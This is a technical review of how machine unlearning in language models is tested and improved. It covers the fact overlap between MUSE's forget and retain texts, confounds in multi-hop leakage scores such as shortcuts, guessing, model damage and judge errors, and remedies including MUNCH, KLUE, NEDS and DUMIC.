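A tester has to know whether the developer wanted a fact removed before counting its survival as a failure. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, found that this is often unclear in MUSE because its forget and retain texts overlap. For example, news articles in both sets may mention that the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in 1472. A retrained baseline would learn the date from the article in the retain set, so an unlearned model that still gives the date should not be counted as a failure.

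The LUCID tool uses a language model to extract triples from the forget and retain texts, then deletes from the forget graph every triple that also occurs in the retain graph. DeepSeek-V3 then writes questions about each remaining triple, using the original passage as context.

| MUSE text | Facts in the forget text | After removing the overlap | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 16,912 | 69,609 |
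| Harry Potter | 41,123 | 27,254 | 111,855 |

About a third of the facts in each forget text were therefore also in the retain text. The overlap was larger for MUSE's own questions about Harry Potter. Their entities matched 2,922 facts in the forget graph, but only 473 remained after deleting those that were also in the fan pages that make up the retain text. These counts are approximate because matching entities is a crude way to link questions with facts.

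The overlap makes unlearning look less effective than it is. On the news text, Jiang and colleagues compared four unlearned models on questions written with and without the overlapping facts. Removing these facts lowered the models' word-overlap scores from 0.24–0.28 to 0.20–0.22. The paper describes this as correcting an overestimate of unlearning, but a lower score here means that the model remembers less, so it corrects an underestimate.

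Jiang and colleagues also report that the number of remembered facts fell by more than 70%. Part of this drop is because the smaller set has 69,609 questions, compared with 126,224 in the larger one. For the model unlearned with task vectors, the share of questions where its answer contained every word of the correct answer fell by about half, from 14.4% to 7.0%.

The same caution applies to the finding that LUCID reveals over a hundred times as many remembered facts as MUSE. Before unlearning, the news model fully matched the answer to 33 of MUSE's 100 questions and 4,688 of LUCID's 69,609, or about 7%. The change after unlearning is more informative. For gradient ascent with a penalty on drift, forget quality was 45% on MUSE's questions but only 21% on LUCID's, though the MUSE figure is uncertain because it comes from just 100 questions.

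LUCID's questions have flaws. Jiang and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the Harry Potter facts were accurate, although the questions and answers were better. The tool also misses overlaps when the two texts express the same fact through different triples.

It is right to leave a fact out of the test because it also appears in the retain text if the developer is allowed to keep it there, as with a historical date. But if a novelist wants her mother's name forgotten, leaving the name out would be wrong, because it would hide the developer's mistake of keeping the name in the retain text.

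LUCID also removes only facts that the retain text states, not those it implies. For example, if the text names the mother of Mira Tolland's twin, it implies who Mira's mother is, but LUCID would not remove that fact. A tester could look for such cases by using a judge like the one in Wei and colleagues' work and giving it the graph of the retain text instead of the model's beliefs.

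## Do single-hop tests always overstate forgetting?

Single-hop tests often overstate forgetting, but not always. Qian and colleagues compared direct questions with six kinds of indirect question. Ordinary chains leaked more than direct questions in 10 of their 18 combinations of model and unlearning method, and less in the other eight. Multi-hop scores also have their own sources of error, which can exaggerate or hide leakage.

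### Six kinds of indirect question

Earlier multi-hop benchmarks mostly used chains of facts, but there are other ways to infer a fact. Qian and colleagues took four patterns of inference from LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning for language models, and added two of their own. The table gives an example of each of the six, for a model that should forget that the invented novelist Mira Tolland was born in Quellby.

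| Structure | Example question | Other information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining (hypothetical syllogism) | In which county was Mira Tolland born? | Quellby is in Westmark |
| Applying a rule (modus ponens) | What did Mira Tolland's birthplace give her when she was born? | Quellby gives every newborn a silver spoon |
| Reasoning back from a denial (modus tollens) | Can Mira Tolland join the Harrow Bay Natives' Club? | Only people born in Harrow Bay can join |
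| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | Mira Tolland was born in one of Westmark's two towns, but not in Harrow Bay. Where was she born? | The two towns are Quellby and Harrow Bay |
| Substituting an alias (Leibniz's law) | Where was the novelist M. T. Orrell born? | M. T. Orrell is Mira Tolland's pen name |
| Combining conditions (conjunctive composition) | Which birthplace do Mira Tolland and Dana Orrell share? | Dana Orrell was also born in Quellby |

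The real questions come from MQuAKE, which already consists of triples, and from the Harry Potter novels, from which a language model first extracted facts, general rules and sets of mutually exclusive options. A program then chained facts when the object of one was the subject of the next, and used facts as combined conditions when two subjects had the same relation to the same object.

GPT-4o turned each match into a question, with instructions not to name the bridge entity or state the forgotten fact. For example, given that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe, it had to ask on which continent he held citizenship without mentioning France.

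The questions were then filtered automatically. One language model split each question back into single-hop questions, and the researchers discarded any question whose parts did not match the original facts. Another model checked that each question had only one correct answer. MQuAKE supplied 500 questions for each structure, and the Harry Potter novels supplied either 50 or 100, as the paper gives both numbers.

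### What the scores look like

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Four were gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and RMU. The other two are newer and act on particular words. Prefix-aware localized unlearning (PALU) evens out the probabilities of the most likely words where a sensitive answer begins. Attention shifting makes the model pay less attention to important words in the forget set and more to those in the retain set.

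The table shows forget quality on Llama in per cent. A lower score means that more of the original accuracy survived.

| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Denial | Elimination | Alias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 33.3 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 59.9 | 44.3 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 39.8 | 69.4 |
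| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 14.6 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 87.9 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | −43.9 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 72.5 |

For task vectors, measured forgetting depends heavily on the kind of question. Forget quality was 59.0% on direct questions, 63.5% on chains, and 27.6% on questions that require reasoning back from a denial. A developer who added only chains to the test would wrongly conclude that the direct questions had been strict enough.

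The next table averages the scores over all three models. Its last column covers only the ten combinations in which direct forget quality was above 50%. In the others, the model had forgotten less than 30%, so they are little help in judging whether successful forgetting carries over.

| Kind of question | Average of all 18 | Combinations below the direct score | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
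| Direct | 44.4 | | 64.1 |
| Chain | 42.7 | 10 | 62.5 |
| Rule | 35.5 | 12 | 57.2 |
| Denial | 33.6 | 12 | 38.7 |
| Elimination | 38.6 | 12 | 38.5 |
| Alias | 47.3 | 11 | 51.7 |
| Combined | 53.0 | 5 | 57.2 |

On average, chains leaked hardly more than direct questions. Chains leaked more in ten combinations, six of which used PALU or attention shifting. The other four were among the 12 combinations that used the four older methods, and none of them used task vectors. The two newer methods may be more sensitive to a change of question because they target particular words, but nobody has tested this.

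Qian and colleagues emphasise that some structures resist unlearning much more than chains do. The lowest of the six indirect scores was below the direct score in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied with it in the other. But if all seven kinds of question were equally affected and the scores differed only by chance, the direct score would be the lowest one time in seven, and the lowest indirect score would be below it in about 15 of the 18 combinations. Choosing the highest indirect score instead could support the opposite conclusion, because it was above the direct score in 15 of the 18.

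A fairer comparison is between the direct score and the average of the six. This average was below the direct score in all ten combinations with strong direct forgetting, at 51% compared with 64%. It was above the direct score in seven of the eight combinations with weak direct forgetting. So direct questions overstated forgetting mainly when the direct score was high. Part of this pattern comes from grouping the combinations by their direct scores, because some high scores are high by chance.

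Chance can't explain everything, though. For gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, elimination had the lowest of the six scores in seven of nine combinations and the second lowest in the other two. If the six structures were equally hard to forget, it would have had the lowest score in only one or two.

### Questions that give away their own answers

Elimination and denial questions account for most of the gap in the last column of the table, and some of them may not need the forgotten fact. In elimination questions, the premises imply the answer. Somebody who knows Westmark's two towns can work out from the question where Mira was born without having learned it, and so could a retrained baseline. A correct answer is therefore not evidence of residual knowledge.

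One of the published Harry Potter questions for denial is what follows if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and someone does not. The question itself implies the answer, which is that this person is not Dumbledore's student. A rule question about what Harry Potter is responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker states that he is one. Another question is what Hagrid and "the giant" have in common, and the answer is that both are giants.

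The quality checks were unlikely to catch this. Three graduates in computer science and telecommunications engineering examined 50 questions of each kind, and the human quality scores were above 98 out of 100. But the graduates checked whether each question could be split into the intended single-hop questions, not whether someone who had never learned the target could answer it. The MQuAKE questions may be better than these examples from the novels, and Qian and colleagues don't say which of the two sources the scores by structure come from.

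The source also affects how precise the scores are. Chance would typically shift a score by about 3 points with 500 questions and by about 10 points with 50. At least one figure remains unexplained. In a later discussion of MQuAKE, Qian and colleagues report a forget quality of 93.0% for PALU on Llama, but that combination scores no higher than 80.6% on any structure.

### How forget quality can be negative

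Five of the 108 indirect forget quality scores are negative, which means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before. Attention shifting scored −54.8% on Llama's rule questions, so accuracy rose to 1.548 times its original level. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the original model answered at most $1/1.548$, or about 65%, of these questions correctly.

Training the model to forget facts is very unlikely to have taught it those facts. More likely, the additional training changed how it handled this type of question, or made its answers easier to mark as correct. Attention shifting also trains on retain data, and when Phi's accuracy on chains rose, Choi and colleagues suspected that such training had taught it their dataset. Four of the five negative scores come from Llama with PALU or attention shifting, which had reduced accuracy on direct questions by only 21%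 and 6%, respectively.

The fifth is different. PALU lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on direct questions by 80.4% but left it almost unchanged on denial questions, with a forget quality of −0.9%. This could be a severe leak, but the same result would be expected if the denial questions contain all the information needed to answer them.

### Shortcuts from the first entity to the last

A model can answer a multi-hop question without working through each hop. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) studied this in models that had not undergone unlearning, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But many texts mention Johansson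 and the United States together, so a model may have learned to connect them directly.

As a control, they used only chains whose first and last entities never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents from public training collections. These documents stood in for the models' actual training data, which is mostly secret. This and other filters reduced about 100,000 candidate questions to the 7,232 in the SOCRATES dataset.

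The control made a large difference. On a comparable dataset that lacked it and the other safeguards, models appeared about three times as good at joining facts silently. Almost all of an older dataset of questions about celebrities would have failed the check, because a search of just one of the public collections found the first and last entities together in 85% of cases.

Some correct multi-hop answers don't come from shortcuts. Among the SOCRATES questions for which GPT-4o knew both facts, it correctly answered 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. Many chains in MQuAKE and FaithUn pass through a country, so a model might well answer these by combining the facts. But the type of bridge can affect a leakage score as much as the unlearning method, so testers should report results for each type separately.

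A shortcut makes the unlearning target seem to have survived when the model is using something else. The question about Jack Torrance is especially vulnerable to this error. Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded chains that go from a novel through its main character to the character's creator, because the first and last entities are probably associated directly. Shah and colleagues' question links the same three kinds of entity in a different order. A correct answer may therefore reveal King's name without showing that the model still knows who wrote *The Shining*.

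None of the main studies of multi-hop leakage after unlearning describes a search of this kind. Shah and colleagues' experiment with TOFU's invented authors comes closest to this control, though the model could still form associations while learning the biographies.

### Guessing among a few plausible answers

Even without a shortcut, a model can guess. There are only seven continents, and for a list of Western celebrities two of them cover most cases. If a model that has forgotten everything relevant still guesses correctly with probability $g$, and the original model's accuracy was $A$, the highest forget quality to expect is

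$$1-\frac{g}{A}$$

If a question has three equally plausible answers, a model that has completely forgotten the fact will still guess correctly about a third of the time. If its original accuracy was 90%, its accuracy falls by only about 63% in relative terms, so perfect forgetting would look like a leak of more than a third. For the same reason, comparing a direct question that has thousands of possible answers with a chained question about a continent exaggerates the difference in forgetting between them.

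Yang, Kassner and colleagues adopted a control from Biran and colleagues. They remove the specific information from a question, for example by asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year "the person" was born, and discard the question if the model still answers correctly. This detects answers that are popular in general.

Removing the name from a question doesn't reveal whether the model guessed from a clue in the name. A model that has never heard of Louis Joseph can guess from his name that he was European, and removing the name removes that clue too. Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded names with the clearest hints, such as the University of Washington in a question about the country. A tester could also replace the name with an invented one from the same language and check whether the answer stays the same.

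Yang and colleagues use three answer options in FaithUn, so the accuracy expected from blind guessing is at least known. Choi and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Qian and colleagues don't describe a check for guessing on their chained questions.

### Questions the model could not answer before

Some multi-hop questions are too hard for a model even before unlearning. Qian and colleagues report that, before unlearning, their three models scored above 80% on direct questions, but the models scored only between 60.6% and 65.8% on the multi-hop questions from MQuAKE.

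Dividing by the original accuracy, as forget quality does, doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly before unlearning. Afterwards it gets 20 of those wrong, but it gets 10 others right that it used to get wrong. These new correct answers offset half of the losses, so accuracy falls only to 55% and forget quality is $1-55/65$, or 15%. But the model has lost 20 of its 65 original correct answers, or 31%.

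The control is to test only questions that the original model answers correctly. Shah and colleagues did this loosely, and FaithUn's definition of faulty unlearning also covers only such questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues required their models to know both single facts, so that a failure on the multi-hop question couldn't be due to a missing fact.

Selecting questions in this way can make forgetting look greater than it was. Some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses, and the model may get these wrong next time even without unlearning. Asking each question in several wordings would remove many lucky guesses.

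Another option is to measure the model's confidence, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* does. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) builds a knowledge graph from text and filters it by the model's calibrated confidence, meaning confidence adjusted to match how often the model is right, so that the test covers facts the model has learned. This is useful for tests of deduction, where a target fact could seem safe from being deduced only because the model never learned one of the supporting facts.

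### Damage that looks like forgetting

The errors described so far mostly make leakage look larger than it is. General damage to the model hides leakage, because a model that can no longer combine facts fails multi-hop questions whether or not the target is still in its weights. Suppose unlearning leaves the target untouched but destroys 20% of the facts the developer wanted to keep. If each two-hop question also needs one fact the developer wanted to keep, forget quality on these questions would be about 20%, even though the model still had the target.

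Qian and colleagues' results for Llama probably include such damage. RMU lowered accuracy by 22% on direct questions, but by more than 80% on alias, elimination and combined-condition questions. Attention shifting lowered it by 6% on direct questions and by 61 to 73% on the other three types. Someone who can say where Mira Tolland was born should usually be able to answer the same question when it uses her pen name. A model that keeps nearly all its direct answers but loses most of its answers to the other types has probably lost the ability to handle those types.

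Their benchmark measures general reasoning with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. In the MQuAKE version of the experiment, Llama's score fell to half of the original after PALU but stayed at 99.2% of it after RMU. Llama's failures on multi-hop questions after PALU may therefore have little to do with the forgotten facts. But a general reasoning test is not enough, because RMU's good score did not reveal its problem with aliases.

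A closer control is a set of chained questions with the same structure that the model should still be able to answer after unlearning. FaithUn included such a set. Choi and colleagues did too, and used it to recognise that larger forget sets had probably caused general damage. Shah and colleagues tested neighbouring facts and common relations, but not chains that the model should retain. Each structure other than chaining would need its own control questions.

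Testers can also put the necessary facts in the prompt and ask the model to combine them. If it still fails, the problem is its reasoning. They can also make the model unlearn an unrelated set of facts to the same degree and measure how much its accuracy on the multi-hop questions drops.

### Errors in marking the answers

Counting the words a written answer shares with the reference answer is an unreliable way to judge whether it is correct. If asked what Azkaban is a prison for, a model might reply "wizards and witches who have committed crimes". The reference answer is "magical criminals", so the word-overlap score is only 0.12, although the two answers mean the same thing. Qian and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the answers.

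A judge can also overstate leakage. In their published instructions for recovery tests, Qian and colleagues tell the judge to accept any reply that contains the correct answer. Under this rule, a model that says it can't tell whether Louis Joseph was a citizen of a country in Europe or Asia would be marked correct. Long, hesitant replies, which unlearning may well produce, would raise the measured leakage. Short answers from a small set, such as continents, are the most likely to appear by chance.

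Yang, Kassner and colleagues wanted to test reasoning that the model does not write out, so they excluded replies that stated the bridge entity or listed several candidates. Another control is to have people grade a sample of the same replies and report how often they disagree with the judge. Qian and colleagues had people assess the questions but do not report checking the judge's verdicts in this way.

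Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, but a correct choice may not reflect knowledge. A 2026 analysis of unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B examined answers to WMDP's biology questions that changed from wrong to right after an attempt to restore the knowledge. The model's written reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of these cases for a version trained with RMU, and in 47% for a version trained with a variant of RMU. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the chosen option or gave no support for it.

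For comparison, among questions the same models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning was sound in only 60 to 63% of cases. Much of the incoherence was therefore a general effect of unlearning, though sound reasoning was still 13 to 23 points less common for the recovered answers. The samples were small and the questions were direct, but FaithUn's chained questions are also multiple choice, so the same problem can affect them. Qian and colleagues also report that deliberate attacks recovered forgotten answers, often more for multi-hop questions than for direct ones, so the quality of recovered answers matters there too.

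### The missing retrained baseline

A retrained baseline would address several of these problems. It has never learned the target, but it has the same shortcuts, can make the same guesses, and can answer any question that gives away its own answer. If it does as well as the unlearned model on the elimination questions, those questions give no evidence of residual knowledge. The baseline can't reveal damage from unlearning, because it hasn't been through unlearning, so the test still needs chains that the unlearned model should be able to answer.

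None of the main studies of multi-hop leakage used a reference model that had never been trained on the forgotten facts. The researchers had little choice for facts about celebrities, but Shah and colleagues could have trained such a model for TOFU's invented authors with little compute.

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) examines image models that have unlearned a category and no longer predict its label. On seven datasets, methods that looked successful by this measure often left information about the category in the models' internal representations. A model trained without the category might also have some of that information, because it learned similar features from other images. The study therefore defines the forgetting gap relative to a model retrained without the category, and counts only the information beyond that baseline as a failure to forget.

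### A test that combines the controls

The same idea gives a stricter measure of multi-hop leakage. Let $S$ be the set of chained questions that meet these conditions:

- The original model knew both facts, answered the chained question, and could not answer it with the name removed.
- The unlearned model fails the direct question about the target in several wordings but still knows the other fact.

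Let $c_u(q)$ be 1 if the unlearned model answers question $q$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $c_b(q)$ be the same for the retrained baseline. The leakage due to residual knowledge is then

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S}\left[c_u(q)-c_b(q)\right]$$

If 200 questions qualify, and the unlearned model answers 80 correctly while the baseline answers 50, the raw leakage is 40%, but only 15 percentage points of that come from residual knowledge. The other 25 points may still matter to someone who wants the information to be inaccessible. The results should also include accuracy on comparable multi-hop questions about knowledge the model was meant to keep, because a damaged model's leakage score would be too low.

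None of the four main studies comes close to using all of these controls.

| Control | Choi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues (FaithUn) | Shah and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions answered before unlearning | No | Yes | Loosely | No |
| Chained questions to keep | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Check for guessing | No | Known chance level | No | No |
| Search for shortcuts | No | No | No | No |
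| Retrained baseline | No | No | No | No |

Invented facts would make such a test practical, but models often can't combine invented facts they learned separately without writing out the steps. Few chained questions might qualify unless the tester allowed written reasoning.

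## Can the leakage be stopped, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce the leakage considerably, but no remedy has yet stopped it without a significant drawback. A system can refuse chained questions, but the fact stays in its weights. More selective training removes some of the leakage, though much remains. Removing supporting facts as well makes the target fact harder to deduce, but it also deletes true and harmless information.

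### Refusing the whole question

MUNCH, which Choi and colleagues proposed along with their test of chained questions, is a procedure for answering questions with two copies of a model, one from before unlearning and one from after. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the question into sub-questions. "What is the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive?" becomes "Who is the chief executive of Tesla?" and "What is the birthplace of that person?"
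2. The original model gives a provisional answer to each sub-question in turn.
3. The unlearned model computes how unlikely it finds each of these answers, as the negative log-probability of the answer's text.
4. If any of these scores is above a threshold, the system replies that it doesn't know. Otherwise it gives the last provisional answer.

The original model supplies the answers because unlearning has made those answers unlikely. If the unlearned model answered instead, it might name somebody else with high confidence, and the system would not refuse. To set the threshold, Choi and colleagues compared the scores for facts to forget with those for facts to keep. The system also stores a list of the forgotten facts, so it can skip the calculation when a sub-question closely matches one of them.

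The table shows probing accuracy on chained questions, in per cent, before and after adding MUNCH to models that had unlearned 523 facts with retain training.

| Model and method | Chained, to forget | Chained, to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 88.3 → 6.8 | 93.0 → 80.5 |
| Llama, DPO | 90.3 → 6.7 | 95.4 → 80.8 |
| Llama, NPO | 90.0 → 7.4 | 95.4 → 86.2 |
| Phi, gradient ascent | 80.9 → 10.1 | 85.3 → 73.2 |
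| Phi, DPO | 91.1 → 11.0 | 95.1 → 82.1 |
| Phi, NPO | 88.5 → 10.8 | 90.2 → 76.8 |

For Llama with NPO, forget quality on the chained questions rose from about 8% to 92%, but accuracy on questions the system should still have answered fell by 9 to 15 percentage points. The drop was larger for other numbers of forgotten facts. With NPO, Llama's accuracy on the chained questions it should still have answered fell from 96.7% to 75.1% after it unlearned 104 facts, and from 84.1% to 67.3% after it unlearned 1,046.

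Some of this loss arises because a single uncertain step blocks the whole answer. The chains the system should still answer have 2.4 hops on average, so if it wrongly refuses 6% of harmless sub-questions, it will lose about 14% of these chains. This is roughly what happened to Llama with gradient ascent. At the same error rate, the system would lose 22% of four-hop chains.

Much of the benefit may not require unlearning. For comparison, Choi and colleagues adapted MeLLo, a method for editing chained answers, to refuse whenever a provisional answer matches a fact on the forget list. Applied to the original Llama model, with GPT-4o splitting and answering the questions, it lowered accuracy on the chains to forget from 98.1% to 17.5% and kept 84.8% on the others. MUNCH blocked more of the forbidden questions, but in two of its three Llama versions it answered fewer of the permitted ones correctly.

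The main weakness of MUNCH is that it keeps the original model, with its knowledge intact, in the system. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't erase anything from the weights and that an attacker might still extract the information. Anyone who steals the original weights can retrieve the forgotten facts by asking for them directly. The list of forgotten facts is a second copy of this information, so a developer who uses MUNCH to answer an erasure request would have to keep the person's data in two places.

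MUNCH also does little to prevent leakage through deduction. If a user asks who the mother of Mira Tolland's twin sister is, neither sub-question requires the forgotten fact, so the system will answer Dana Orrell unless unlearning happened to damage one of the two facts it needs.

### Changing only the neurons that hold the fact

Yang and colleagues try to make the unlearning itself more precise. They argue that training a model against an answer often just makes the answer's words, such as "basketball" for LeBron James, less likely in any context, while the model keeps the fact and can still use it to answer chained questions. Their method, KLUE, looks for the neurons that connect the question to its answer and updates only those.

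It first estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer. If $h_i^l$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $l$ of the question $q$, and $P(a|q)$ is the probability of the answer $a$, the contribution is

$$A_i(q,a) = \max_l\left[h_i^l \times \frac{\partial P(a|q)}{\partial h_i^l}\right]$$

The derivative measures how much the answer's probability would change with a small change in the activation. A high score can still belong to a neuron that raises "basketball" after any question. To remove such neurons, KLUE pairs the same answer with $N$ randomly chosen questions $q'$ and subtracts the average contribution there:

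$$I_i(q,a) = A_i(q,a) - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{q'} \max\left(A_i(q',a),\,0\right)$$

Yang and colleagues use five random questions and set $\alpha$ to 10, which makes the penalty severe. They then apply gradient ascent with retain training to the 5% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores. In each round they train only on questions the model still answers correctly, because further training on questions it has forgotten mostly causes damage.

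The next table compares KLUE with the best existing method for each model. The second and third columns show how many percentage points less accurate the model was on chains containing a forgotten fact than on other chains. These gaps are derived from FaithUn's combined score. The last column shows KLUE's effect on direct questions about other facts.

| Model | Best existing method | KLUE | Other facts, before → after KLUE |
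|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 16 | 86.0% → 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 21 | 89.9% → 89.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | 8 | 87.3% → 77.6% |

KLUE was clearly more selective than existing methods on the two Gemma models, but no better on Llama's chains. Even in the best case, it affected chains less than half as much as single facts. Gemma-2-9B was 49 points less accurate on reworded questions about the forgotten facts than on direct questions about other facts; for chains, the gap was 21 points.

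The penalty for general-purpose neurons seems to matter most. Without it, the difference on Gemma-2-2B's chains fell from 16 points to 2, a smaller difference than when KLUE updated all the neurons. This supports the idea that ordinary unlearning works partly by suppressing words, but FaithUn's chained test is too small to establish it.

In one example, after KLUE made Gemma forget Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, the probability Gemma gave to the US dollar as her country's currency fell from 0.576 to 0.216, well below the 0.333 expected from random guessing. The model may therefore have learned to avoid the right answer, which would itself be a trace of the information. One example can't show whether this happens often.

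### Holding the neighbouring facts in place

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, instead try to hold the facts around the target fixed so that unlearning can't spread to them. Their benchmark, Graph Oblivion and Node Erasure, takes facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge such as what objects are used for. The multi-hop tests use only Wikidata, because everyday facts often have several right answers.

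For each target, the benchmark has direct questions, paraphrases, inverse questions that start from the object, and chains of two or three hops. One chain goes from a film to its director and then to the director's country of citizenship. There are 254 two-hop questions, 63 three-hop questions, and 193 chained fill-in-the-blank sentences. Unlearning trains the model only on the direct questions.

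Dahal and colleagues choose facts to keep that have the same subject as the target but whose objects are more than three steps from the target's object in the graph. If the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, for example, they may keep his birthplace. The distance requirement makes it unlikely that a retained fact reveals the target, but it also excludes the closely related facts that unlearning damages most from the test of retained knowledge.

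Their unlearning method, NEDS (Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping), adds a term to NPO. For each target it selects the ten most similar facts from the surrounding graph, which serve as anchors, and trains the model to keep answering them:

$$L = L_{NPO} + \lambda \sum_{n} w_n\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n|x_n)\right]$$

Here $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the question and answer for anchor $n$, $w_n$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The first term makes the target's answer less likely and the second keeps the neighbours' answers likely, which should separate what the model forgets from what it keeps.

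Except in the last column, each score in the table is one minus the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply, so a higher score means more forgetting. The last column gives the share itself, for facts the model should keep.

| Model and method | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
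| Llama-3-8B, in-context unlearning | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

On Llama, NEDS appears to stop the leakage completely while keeping nearly all the other knowledge. On Mistral, NPO stopped the leakage as well as NEDS did, without anchors, but kept less of the other knowledge. Mistral also had less to forget, because it got fewer than half of the words right on multi-hop questions before any unlearning.

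The perfect score on Llama is suspicious. The answers to the chained questions are places and languages, so even a model that had never learned the facts should sometimes guess right by saying "English" or "United States". A model that never does may have stopped giving sensible answers to any chained question. GONE can't rule this out because it has no chained questions that the model should still answer.

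NEDS made the information in Llama slightly less accessible but did not remove it. After NEDS, the model still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.79 on direct questions and 0.75 on multi-hop ones, compared with 0.94 and 0.88 before. Dahal and colleagues conclude, against their own results, that NEDS removes knowledge rather than hiding it, partly because the model doesn't refuse to answer.

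NEDS also reportedly works when unrelated facts replace 80% of the anchors. But in that experiment, NEDS with all its proper anchors scored 0.062 for forgetting on direct questions, below the 0.074 that Llama scored before unlearning in the main test. The model had apparently not forgotten anything, so we can learn little from the result about how robust the method is.

On RWKU, NEDS lowered the model's score on the forgotten people from 79.6 to 50.9, further than the other methods did. But accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 57.7, while the other methods kept it between 81.9 and 86.7. Each score lost about 36% of its starting value. Dahal and colleagues attribute the damage to neighbouring facts to RWKU itself, because it has no graph to mark the boundary and its neighbouring facts are closely entangled with the targets. Another likely reason is that the retain examples came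 from RWKU's tests of general ability, so they did little to protect the facts around each person.

Even when the anchors work as intended, they can make deduction easier, because the facts most similar to a target are often the ones that support it. If the target is the name of Mira Tolland's mother, the anchors might include who her twin sister is and who the twin's mother is. NEDS would then train the model to remember the two facts from which the name can be deduced.

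### Searching for the facts that support a target

A developer who wants to block deduction has to find those supporting facts first. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* introduces DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), which chooses the facts to unlearn along with the target. An existing method such as NPO then unlearns them.

Suppose the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. DUMIC starts its search at Ron by prompting the model for facts about him, then collects the people and things mentioned in the reply, perhaps Arthur Weasley and Hogwarts. A single reply covers only part of what the model has learned, so DUMIC also examines the model's activations as the reply is generated. The Jacobian lens translates activations from an intermediate layer into words, some of which refer to entities missing from the reply, such as Molly Weasley.

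These words are noisy, so an entity found in the activations may have no real connection with Ron. DUMIC therefore prompts the model to state whether a relation exists for each candidate and what it is. If the model gives one, the entity becomes the next starting point. At the last permitted step, DUMIC only checks whether each entity it has reached is connected with Ginny.

Many paths from Ron to Ginny don't support the target fact that they are siblings. Both attended Hogwarts, but so did hundreds of other pupils. A second language model therefore reads the facts on each path and judges, without using outside knowledge, whether they jointly support the target. The path through Hogwarts fails this check, while the path through Arthur passes because he is the father of both. DUMIC then tests the original model on each remaining fact with a multiple-choice question that includes "Unknown"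 as an option, and keeps only the facts that the model gets right with enough confidence.

The researchers tested the search on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B, using the 100 facts from the novels with the most supporting paths. Adding the activations helped more on Gemma, where the share of targets with at least one valid path rose from 76% with replies alone to 93%. On Qwen, it rose from 91% to 96%. The search took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma, so computing time is a small part of what the search requires.

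### The cheapest cut

To block a path, the developer needs to remove only one of its facts. DUMIC chooses these facts by giving each one a cost equal to the model's calibrated confidence in it. It then looks for the set $C$ with the lowest total cost that contains at least one fact from every path in the supporting graph:

$$C^* = \arg\min_C \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

where $u(t)$ is the confidence in fact $t$. This is a minimum cut, a standard problem in graph theory, like finding the cheapest set of roads to close so that nobody can drive from one town to another.

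For Ron and Ginny, suppose the search found two paths with the following invented confidences:

| Path | Link to Ron | Link to Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur | Arthur is Ron's father, 0.95 | Arthur is Ginny's father, 0.90 |
| Through Molly | Molly is Ron's mother, 0.92 | Molly is Ginny's mother, 0.70 |

A cut must remove one fact from each row, so there are four possible cuts. The one with the lowest total cost removes the two links to Ginny ($0.90+0.70=1.60$). The total would be 1.87 for the two links to Ron and 3.47 for all four facts. DUMIC therefore unlearns three facts, the sibling relation and Ginny's two parents, and the model should still retain the facts about Ron's parents.

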